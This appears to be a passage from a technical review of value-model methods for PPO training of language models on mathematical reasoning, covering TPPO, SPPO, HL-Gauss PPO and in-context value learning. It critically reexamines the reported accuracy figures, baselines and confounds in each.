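### TPPO and the direction of change

PPO's value model can get the direction of a jump wrong as well as its size. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested this with Qwen3-8B-Base, again with lambda at 1 and no KL penalty. At each of five checkpoints, they took 512 responses and made Monte Carlo estimates of the value at nine positions in each, using 128 continuations per position. PPO's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. When the policy wrongly claimed in one response that x = 0 was the only solution to an equation, the Monte Carlo value dropped by 0.992, but the prediction rose by 0.036.

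These percentages make the value model look somewhat worse than it is, because the test counts every nonzero change in the Monte Carlo values, including changes caused by noise, and even a perfect value model would disagree with some of those. But about two thirds of the changes at the last checkpoint were larger than one standard error, compared with the roughly one third expected from noise alone, so there were many real changes to predict.

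Wang and colleagues propose a value model that adds up evidence as the response goes on. If $V$ is the chance of success, its log-odds are $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$. By Bayes' rule, each new token changes them by

$$\log \frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})} .$$

A token raises the odds of success if it is more common in responses that go on to succeed than in those that fail.

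In the running example, the chance of success after the error is 0.73, or odds of 2.7. The policy notices the error in 98.6% of the responses that succeed and 29.6% of those that fail. Noticing the error therefore multiplies the odds by 3.3, to 9, which raises the chance of success to 0.90. Missing it multiplies the odds by 0.019, to 0.053, which lowers the chance to 0.05.

TPPO (tracking-value PPO) builds this structure into the value model. The network outputs one number per token, and the sum of the numbers so far is the predicted log-odds of success. Training compares the resulting probabilities with the final outcome, using cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicting probabilities) instead of squared error. TPPO needs no extra continuations.

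A sum like this can still represent flat predictions, and nothing forces the outputs to match the true ratios. Its likely advantage is that once the network outputs a negative number in response to an error, all later predictions stay lower unless later outputs offset it. An ordinary value model has to infer the error again from every later prefix.

To isolate the effect, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained three value models on its responses. An ordinary value model trained with squared error predicted the direction of change correctly 50.51% of the time, one trained with cross-entropy 50.70%, and TPPO's 52.71%. For changes larger than one standard error, TPPO's model was correct 53.94% of the time and the others about 51%.

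Task scores improved far more. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.6 with PPO and 41.6 with TPPO, while Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 37.5 with PPO and 45.9 with TPPO.

### Why the scores improved so much more

The frozen-policy test understates the difference in real training, where the policy and the value model affect each other. Over the last four checkpoints, TPPO led PPO by 3.9 to 6.8 points on direction, mostly because PPO got worse.

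At lambda = 1, the noise in the advantages depends on how far the value model's prediction is from the true value, not on whether the prediction last moved up or down. On AIME responses, TPPO's predictions were closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position tested.

The choice of loss seems to matter separately. Ordinary PPO trained better with cross-entropy than with squared error, although there was almost no difference in direction between the two in the frozen-policy test. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early. The cross-entropy version of PPO restricts predictions to between 0 and 1, a constraint that Qi and colleagues had already found to stabilise training.

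Wang and colleagues also report that the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with a Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. This is weak evidence of better credit assignment, because sign agreement depends little on the value model's accuracy. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the prediction is between them, the advantage is always positive for a correct response and negative for an incorrect one. The signs can disagree only if the prediction is out of range or the reference advantage is zero. The reference advantage is zero when all 128 continuations end the same way as the original response, so the measure mostly reflects how many prefixes still have an uncertain outcome.

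The data on changes in value support this reading. The table compares the reported gain with the difference in how many intervals between neighbouring positions had any change in Monte Carlo value.

| Training step | Intervals with a change, PPO | Intervals with a change, TPPO | Difference | Reported gain in sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 58.7% | 72.5% | 13.8 | 15.3 |
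| 300 | 53.4% | 68.2% | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 47.5% | 67.3% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 48.6% | 67.6% | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The two columns on the right are nearly the same. TPPO's policy left more outcomes open partway through a response, which fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the policy's choices narrowed more slowly under TPPO. This may well be a benefit, but it is a property of the policy rather than the value model.

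If the benefit came mainly from reducing noise, it should be larger in small batches. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO at many batch sizes and found that a value model helps most when batches are small. In their mathematics runs, PPO that relied only lightly on its value model lost its lead over GRPO at 256 responses per update. But TPPO's gain on the 8B model was slightly smaller in the smaller batch. It was 8.4 points with eight responses per prompt and 7.5 with one, which meant an eighth as many responses per update. This is some evidence against noise reduction as the main cause.

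The size of TPPO's gain also depends on the PPO baseline. The value-flattening study trained the same two models with PPO and tested them on the same seven benchmarks as Wang and colleagues, and its scores for the untrained models were within half a point of theirs. After PPO training, however, the 8B model scored 48.5 in the value-flattening study and 37.5 in Wang and colleagues'. The two studies used different training problems and settings, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods, but ordinary PPO evidently had room to improve by more than TPPO's 8.4 points without a new value model.

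One appendix result raises doubts about whether TPPO's value model tracks jumps. Its first output, the predicted log-odds before any reasoning, averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005. That is a predicted chance of success of about 49% for nearly every problem, easy or hard. Later outputs averaged −0.0005 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.002. In the running example, missing the error lowers the log-odds by 3.9. Spread over 20 tokens, that is about 0.2 per token, or a hundred times the standard deviation of the later outputs. If these figures describe a fully trained value model, its predictions rarely jump.

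Predictions also drift downwards on average. Over 4,000 tokens, the average drift would lower a prediction from 49% to about 10%, which would tie predicted value closely to length. The average may exaggerate this, since failed responses tend to be longer and so contribute more of the tokens.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

*Start Classifying* (2026) gives more evidence that the loss matters. Its method, HL-Gauss PPO, divides the value range into 101 bins and trains the value model to assign a probability to each. The target is a narrow bell curve around the observed outcome, and PPO uses the average of the predicted distribution as the value estimate. Lambda was 1, and the policy update was the same as in the baseline.

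Compared with the results of 256 continuations per prefix on AIME 2024, the squared-error value model's predictions were too high for prefixes that were likely to fail and too low for those likely to succeed. Flat predictions would produce this pattern, because they don't move far enough in either direction as the outcome becomes clear. HL-Gauss reduced the squared error of the predictions by 19.4%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five competition benchmarks rose from 15.88 to 18.74.

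A simpler version with two bins, for success and failure, scored 15.50. This is essentially a value model trained with cross-entropy, so the result conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that cross-entropy alone helped. The benefit of changing the loss may depend on the rest of the training setup.

With HL-Gauss, correct and incorrect responses get advantages of about equal size, averaging +0.458 and −0.466, compared with +0.227 and −0.597 with squared error. The paper also treats this as a good sign. But if the values are accurate, the advantages average zero across all responses, so the two sizes should be equal only if half of the responses are correct. The Monte Carlo comparison is better evidence that the predictions improved.

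### What flat predictions imply about revision

The 2025 repairs did not remove this weakness. The flattening study and TPPO both used lambda = 1 for the policy and the value model, and neither used a KL penalty. The final reward therefore counted in full toward every value target, so reward decay over long responses can't explain the flat values. The flattening study also warmed up its value model before training the policy, though more briefly than ByteDance did.

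The Monte Carlo values jumped while the value model's predictions did not, so the results only partly support DeepSeek's argument that later revision makes early text a poor guide to the final reward. If revision were the whole explanation, the true values would also have stayed flat until the policy noticed or missed its error. In the response with the false claim about x = 0, the Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, which means that the policy almost never recovered from the error. The value model's predictions did not reflect that drop.

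Revision could still make the problem worse by shrinking the differences in value that the value model has to learn, but none of these studies compared policies that revise often with policies that rarely do.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which write long, self-correcting reasoning. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict success from the models' internal states. Their main probe was trained much like a value model at lambda = 1, using the response's final outcome as the target at every prefix. They also sampled continuations to find the step after which an incorrect response had almost no chance of recovering.

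The probe distinguished correct from incorrect responses fairly well, but only slightly better than a classifier that used simple text features. At the end of the 8B model's responses that had become unrecoverable partway through, the probe rated 81% as more likely right than wrong. It did the same for 47% of incorrect responses that stayed recoverable throughout. No single probe located the point where a response became unrecoverable better than a rule that used only the response's length.

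For the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe on a better target, the success rates of sampled continuations, but it too did worse than the length rule. The shared outcome may therefore not be the only obstacle, although a probe only reads the states of a frozen model, while a full value model can change its own states during training.

The point of no return usually came late in the response. Zhu and colleagues found that most errors in failed responses begin early, so the policy may still be able to recover for a long stretch after its mistake, as DeepSeek's argument assumes. The definition of the point of no return probably exaggerates that stretch, because a prefix counted as recoverable if even one of eight continuations succeeded. The chance of success was also usually low already just before that point, so many of these responses had no sharp drop for a value model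 to detect.

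## Asking the value model for less, or letting it read more

The value models in these tests missed large changes in the chance of success, but their only input was the prompt and the text so far. One 2026 paper reduces the task to a single prediction per problem, made before the policy writes anything. Another keeps a prediction at every token but also gives the value model other attempts at the same problem. If chance alone made the reward unpredictable from partial text, adding those attempts to the input should not improve the predictions.

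### One prediction per problem

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots PPO's value predictions for correct and incorrect responses to ten randomly chosen problems. The curves overlapped for most of each response and typically separated only in the last few tokens. The paper calls this the tail effect and concludes that PPO assigns credit by a token's position rather than its contribution.

A perfect value model would show part of this pattern too. PPO ran at lambda = 1, so each token's advantage was the final reward minus the prediction. Near the end of a correct response, the prediction approaches 1 and the advantage approaches zero, as it should once the answer is nearly certain. The overlap earlier in the response is more worrying, but the plots include no Monte Carlo values, so they can't show whether the outcome was still uncertain there. The studies of value flattening found large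 jumps in the true value partway through responses, so the overlap is probably at least partly the value model's error.

Sequence-level PPO (SPPO) avoids the problem by treating the whole response as one action. The value model takes only the prompt and predicts the policy's chance of success, $V(x)$. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage,

$$A = R - V(x).$$

The value model trains with cross-entropy, and the policy update still clips each token separately. The method resembles GRPO, but a learned prediction replaces the group's average reward, so one response per problem is enough.

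Wang and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models on mathematics, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per problem | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO | 8 | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 1 | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO, 1.5B value model | 1 | – | 58.56 |

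SPPO leads GRPO by a point or less, and there are no repeated runs, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. Two other methods that give each response a single advantage, RLOO and ReMax, scored slightly below GRPO. The published training commands for RLOO and ReMax include a KL penalty on the reward with beta set to 0.001, although the paper gives beta as 0. At a drift of 0.01 nats per token, the penalty would lower a maximum-length response's reward by about 0.08, so the comparison with these two methods is slightly confounded.

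The larger gain is in compute. SPPO matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast, and its 7B policy reached an average of about 58 in roughly 22 hours. Some of that speed may come from the batch sizes. For the 7B policy, both methods used 512 problems and made 16 policy updates per batch, but SPPO generated 512 responses per batch and GRPO generated 4,096. SPPO therefore made eight times as many updates per response. A GRPO run with 64 problems per batch would have been a fairer test of speed.

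Replacing the 7B value model with a 1.5B one cut peak memory by 12.8% without lowering the score. But *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that in ordinary PPO, a single small value model did worse than one as large as the policy. This difference fits the idea that judging a problem's difficulty is easier than judging a half-finished solution.

### Why a cruder prediction could do better

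Wang and colleagues attribute SPPO's advantage over PPO to removing the bias of token-level credit assignment. But at lambda = 1, an inaccurate value model adds noise, not bias, apart from the effects of clipping. PPO and SPPO then differ only in their baselines, and accurate token-level predictions would make the better baseline. SPPO's higher scores suggest that PPO's token-level predictions were worse than a constant baseline.

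The change of loss does not explain the result, because ordinary PPO with cross-entropy also deteriorated on the 1.5B policy. Wang and colleagues stopped both PPO runs at 500 steps. Token-level PPO does not always fail, since Open-Reasoner-Zero's PPO was stable at the same lambda with far more responses per update.

SPPO's predictions were only moderately accurate. Wang and colleagues compared them with the policy's success rate over 64 attempts at each of 200 problems and found a correlation of 0.64. The true rates clustered near 0 and 1, while the predictions clustered around 0.6 to 0.7. The value model predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. SPPO's value model therefore understates the differences between problems, much as PPO's understates the differences within a response. On a problem the policy never solves, every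 token gets an advantage of about −0.5, whereas GRPO would give zero.

The paper also compares PPO with SPPO on five simulated control tasks with a single success-or-failure reward at the end. PPO made little or no progress on two of them, a hopping robot and a car that has to climb a hill, while SPPO solved both. Neither task involves text that the policy can revise, so revision can't be the only reason that step-by-step values fail. However, the paper doesn't give lambda for these tests, and if it was low, PPO could have failed because the reward signal faded over 1,000 steps.

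SPPO gives an error the same credit as its later correction in the same response. Hou and colleagues provide some evidence that finer credit helps. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems over several turns, with Python code run between turns. After 400 steps, the model scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 with a value for each token, and 85.8% or 87.3% with one value per turn, depending on how they calculated that value.

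They also tried a baseline similar to SPPO's, the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem. It reached 79.8%, against 97.3% for their full method and 80.4% for the model before reinforcement learning, so it produced no gain. But GRPO, which also gives every token in a response the same advantage, reached 93.5% with the same clipping rule. The running average therefore probably failed because it was out of date, and the benefit of token-level credit looks closer to four points than to seventeen.

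### Showing the value model other attempts

A value model that is given only a prefix has to infer both the right answer and what the policy is likely to generate next. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about both by putting other responses to the same problem, each labelled with its reward, before the prefix that the model has to evaluate.

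Qwen3-1.7B generated 32 responses to each problem in a large set of mathematics problems. The value model, built from the same 1.7B model, learned to predict the outcome of a response from any of its prefixes, given the other responses to that problem and their rewards. With enough other responses, it can estimate the value at the start from their average reward. For later prefixes, it can compare the reasoning so far with responses that succeeded or failed.

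The value model can use information that the policy doesn't have, and the baseline will still cancel on average, as long as that information reveals nothing more about which token the policy will sample next. Other attempts at the same prompt meet this condition because the policy generates them independently. The rest of the same response can't be used this way, because it begins with the token being judged.

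Showing the value model the response's own reward is worse still. The best prediction at every prefix is then the reward itself, so the advantage at lambda = 1 is $R - R = 0$ for every token, and the policy learns nothing.

Manvi and colleagues tested this with a value model that saw the whole response and its reward. Its training loss fell to zero, and its predictions on new data had zero correlation with those of their main value model. They say that this model learned from the same targets as the others in the test. That is hard to reconcile with a loss of zero, because knowing the outcome would not let a network reproduce another network's estimates exactly. The algebraic argument does not depend on this test.

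The independence condition guarantees an unbiased update only at lambda = 1. At lower settings the predictions have to be accurate as well.

### How much of the error was missing information

To measure accuracy, Manvi and colleagues took 16 responses, chose nine evenly spaced positions in each, and sampled eight continuations from each one. The table gives the average squared difference between the prediction and the success rate of the continuations.

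| What the value model reads | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and prefix | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Prompt, prefix and other attempts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The error fell by more than half in every part of the response. The value is an average over possible continuations, and the other attempts can only help the value model estimate that average, because they don't affect the response being evaluated. The error they removed must therefore have come from information the value model lacked or had not inferred, rather than from chance in how a single continuation ends.

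The ordinary value model was a weak baseline, however. Its squared error in the middle third was 0.29, while always predicting 0.5 would give at most 0.25. The better value model was still far from accurate there, since its squared error of 0.12 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.35. Sampling noise from using only eight continuations explains at most 0.03 of that 0.12. The exact figures could also change considerably in a larger sample, because each third has only 48 positions, all from the same 16 responses.

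Manvi and colleagues also gave one value model the correct answer but no other attempts. Its training loss was lower than with the prefix alone, but higher than with 32 attempts. In the test that varied what the value model could see, its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with those of the main value model, against 0.57 with no extra information. Knowing the answer evidently helps, and knowing how the policy tends to behave seems to help further. *Bringing Value Models Back* supports the second point, reporting that even GPT-5 was an inaccurate value model when it lacked enough information about the policy.

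More attempts kept improving the predictions, with diminishing returns. On AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 problems, the loss was roughly proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −0.16, so doubling the attempts lowers the loss by about 10%.

Past results can also help with SPPO's simpler question. In *$V_0$*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) predict whether a policy will solve a new problem from its results on other problems. They measured how well the predictions ranked problems by the policy's success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first pass through the training problems, their model scored between 0.88 and 0.89 for three policies, while an ordinary value model scored between 0.64 and 0.73. The gap narrowed as the ordinary value model learned, and for one policy it almost disappeared. Reading a policy's record therefore seems most useful early on, before the value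 model has learned the same thing through training.

### Training the policy on the better predictions

Manvi and colleagues then used the predictions to train the 1.7B policy on 1,024 of its responses, one for each of 1,024 problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. They report accuracy on four benchmarks:

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48 | 45.55 | 72.35 | 80.89 |
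| GRPO | 18.96 | 58.05 | 79.60 | 84.95 |
| PPO, lambda = 0.99 | 17.29 | 55.08 | 78.90 | 83.76 |
| PPO with other attempts, lambda = 0.99 | 16.56 | 57.42 | 79.75 | 83.53 |
| PPO, lambda = 0 | 11.46 | 47.81 | 71.50 | 80.38 |
| PPO with other attempts, lambda = 0 | 29.27 | 70.31 | 84.65 | 86.85 |

At lambda = 0, each token's advantage is the change in predicted value across that token, and the final reward directly affects only the last token's advantage. The policy learned little or got slightly worse with ordinary value predictions, but with the better predictions it outperformed every other method, beating GRPO by about 10 points on AIME.

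This gain must have come from the way the value model's predictions changed within responses, since GRPO already uses the average success rate on each problem. Flat value models lack those changes. A value model that repeated the average throughout a response would give every token except the last an advantage of zero.

It is less clear why the better predictions made no difference at a lambda of 0.99. Manvi and colleagues say that a high lambda relies on the observed reward and so discards the token-level detail, but this is true only near the end of a response. For a token 1,000 tokens earlier, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004, and value predictions make up almost all of the signal. Noise seems a more likely explanation. At 0.99, each token also gets credit for changes caused by roughly the next hundred tokens, and 1,024 responses may be too few to average out those changes.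 An accurate value model at lambda = 0 avoids that noise.

One of their examples shows the behaviour that DeepSeek thought would be hard to predict. The policy first answers 1 to a problem about packing squares, then withdraws that answer and writes 1/2, which is correct, and the predicted value rises. In two failed responses, the prediction drops where the policy commits to a wrong formula or makes an arithmetic slip, well before the final answer. These are selected examples without Monte Carlo values, so they don't show how often the value model gets such changes right. The value model had also read other attempts labelled right or wrong, which makes a wrong answer much easier to recognise than from the prefix alone.

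The comparison with GRPO also needs some care, because the count of 1,024 training responses leaves out the other attempts given to the value model as input, up to 31 for each problem. A fuller comparison would include the compute used to generate and process those attempts. Responses can be up to 32,000 tokens long, so 32 attempts could in the worst case require an input of about a million tokens. Access to more data is not enough by itself, though, because fine-tuning the policy on correct responses from the whole original collection reached only 13.02% on AIME.

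These results come from one small model on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The value model was fixed, and the policy had a single round of training on stored predictions. In ordinary reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so its older attempts become less useful for predicting what it will do next. Setting lambda = 0, which relies heavily on the value model, could then fail quickly.

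### Evidence from longer training

Venkatraman and colleagues tested a similar idea with a value model that kept learning alongside the policy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 650 steps to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. For each response, the value model could read three other attempts and their rewards. Averaged over three runs, the policy earned more reward with this value model than with a group average, and slightly less with an ordinary value model than with the group average. Because lambda was 1, the extra information could help only by reducing noise. The value model did explain more of the variance in rewards. The benefit was largest in Sudoku, where the value model saw the completed grid and didn't have to solve the puzzle to judge a move.

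But a value model does not necessarily need extra input. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept a value model that reads only the prefix and changed the responses used to pretrain it before reinforcement learning. These responses normally come from the initial policy. In the paper's 35-billion-parameter model, only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A value model pretrained on the initial policy's responses is likely to associate length with failure, and that association becomes wrong as the policy improves.

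Shen and colleagues therefore pooled responses from weaker and stronger policies. The resulting value model was more accurate early in reinforcement learning, and the policy reached a higher score in the same number of updates. The two pretraining sets differed in size, so the wider range of responses may not fully explain these gains. Shen and colleagues did not test whether either value model used response length.

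Their complete method averaged 80.5 over seven benchmarks with the 35B model, against 76.4 for an improved version of GRPO. About 1.5 points of the difference came from using the value model to choose problems of medium difficulty. With a 397-billion-parameter model and no such selection, their method averaged 87.3 over five benchmarks, against 85.1 for the improved GRPO. Their runs used a length-adaptive lambda that lets about half of the final reward reach the first token, so they depended much less on the value model than Manvi and colleagues' runs at lambda = 0. Training and running the value model made each policy update take 27% to 40% longer.
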